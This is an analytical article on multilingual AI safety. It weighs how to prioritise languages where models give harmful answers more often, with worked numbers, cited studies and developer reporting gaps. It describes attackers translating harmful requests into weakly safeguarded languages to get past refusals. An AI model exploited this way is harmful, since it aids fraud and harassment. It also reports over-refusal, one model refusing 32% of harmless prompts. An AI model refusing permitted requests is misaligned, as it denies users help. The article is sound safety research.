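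A fair test would train one copy of a model on half of the high-τ pairs and another on the same number of randomly chosen pairs. Testers would then compare the two copies on the remaining high-τ pairs and on harmless twins. If the copy trained on high-τ pairs did no better, broad multilingual training would be the simpler choice.

Translated prompts won't reveal all of these failures. When Neuwinger and colleagues filled the gaps in their prompts with local groups and institutions, the prompts succeeded about as often as they did with generic terms. But of the harmful behaviours that got through with at least one version, fewer than half got through with both. Native speakers who write prompts about local harms would find failures that translators miss.

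### How a small share can hide a large injustice

The main objection to setting priorities by variance is that a small between-group share of the variance can hide a serious injustice. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are in language A, and the model gives harmful answers to 4% of them. The other 10% are in language B, and the model gives harmful answers to 20% of those. Out of 10,000 harmful requests, 560 get a harmful answer, 360 in A and 200 in B.

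The variance between the languages is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.16² = 0.0023, and the total variance is 0.056 × 0.944 = 0.0529. Language therefore explains only about 4% of the variance, but B's users receive 36% of the harmful answers while sending 10% of the requests. Bringing B to A's level would prevent 160 harmful answers, or 29% of the total.

The share is small partly because few requests are in B. If only 1% of requests were in B, language would explain 0.6% of the variance, although a request in B would still be five times as likely to get a harmful answer. The variance share measures how well language predicts a single answer, so it is a poor measure of how fairly a model treats speakers of a minority language. A developer who used it to decide which languages matter would almost always neglect small ones.

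The division still has some use despite the objection. Once a developer has decided to help B's users, it matters whether their extra failures are spread over all requests or concentrated in a few.

### Four aims that disagree

A developer might want to minimise harmful answers, protect every language equally, protect the worst-off group, or stop attackers from exploiting the language with the weakest safeguards. Adding a language C to the example shows where these aims conflict. It receives about one harmful request in 10,000, and the model gives harmful answers to 60% of the harmful requests in C. Suppose the developer can make only one of the changes below.

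| Change | Harmful answers per 10,000 requests | Rate in A | Rate in B | Rate in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 560 | 4% | 20% | 60% |
| Halve the rate in A | 380 | 2% | 20% | 60% |
| Bring B to A's level | 400 | 4% | 4% | 60% |
| Bring C to B's level | 560 | 4% | 20% | 20% |
| Refuse everything in C | 560 | 4% | 20% | 0% |

A developer who wants the fewest harmful answers should work on A. Halving A's rate prevents 180 harmful answers, slightly more than bringing B to A's level. But B's rate would then be ten times A's instead of five times, and language's share of the variance would double to about 8%.

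Equal protection favours B, since A and B together receive almost all the requests. But raising A's rate to 20% would also make the two languages equal, so this aim needs a further rule that no language may become less safe. Equality between languages also matters to people who never use the model, because a fraudster who asks for a scam message in B will probably send it to people who speak B.

Speakers of language C are the worst off, but helping them prevents fewer than one harmful answer per 10,000 requests. Attackers can also exploit C, because anyone can translate a request into it. Refusing every request in C would stop them from using it but leave its speakers with no service. Attackers could also switch to language B, where one request in five still succeeds, so securing only the weakest language has limited value.

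Published scores show similar conflicts. In the older harmlessness scores that Yong and colleagues re-examined, ChatGPT averaged 85.6 and Google's PaLM 2 averaged 82.2. But ChatGPT scored only 62.6 in Bengali, its worst language, while PaLM 2 never fell below 70.1. Anyone most concerned with the worst-off group would therefore pick PaLM 2 despite its lower average.

The aims also change once developers consider users who make harmless requests. In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to only 0.4% of translated prompts from their main test set, but it refused 32% of the matching harmless prompts. A developer who looked only at harmful requests would find that such a model did well on all four aims.

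Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, examined this loss of helpfulness in English and five other languages. They compared four large open models with versions that lacked the refusal direction. They asked both versions harmless questions that look risky, and an AI judge chose the more helpful answer. In most of the other languages, safety training reduced helpfulness more than in English and prevented fewer harmful answers. Qwen3 lost little helpfulness in some languages, but its safety training also had little effect there.

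Refusals explained only part of the loss. On two of the three question sets, refusal rates hardly differed, and the loss came mainly from less complete and less practical answers. A developer who tracks only refusals would miss this loss. Removing the refusal direction is an imperfect stand-in for a model that never had safety training, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

Safety training should probably have different aims for different harms. A single useful answer about building a biological weapon could do enormous damage in any language, so for such requests the language with the weakest safeguards should come first, however few people use it. The damage from fraud or harassment grows with the number of harmful answers, so a language like B is more urgent than C.

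### Which languages developers cover

Developers publish too little for outsiders to tell which aim they follow. Yong and colleagues reviewed 24 system reports in 2025, and only five described both multilingual safety training and red-teaming. That leaves at least 15 widely multilingual models with no public account that covers both. Anthropic's 2026 system cards report multilingual tests, but only in seven widely spoken languages.

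Public test data has a similar gap. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 papers on multilingual safety published between 2021 and 2025. It found that 89.7% of the data sets included at least one language from the best-resourced class, while 7.7% included one from the class with almost no digital text. A developer who wanted to protect the worst-off group, or find the language attackers would choose, would usually have to build the test first.
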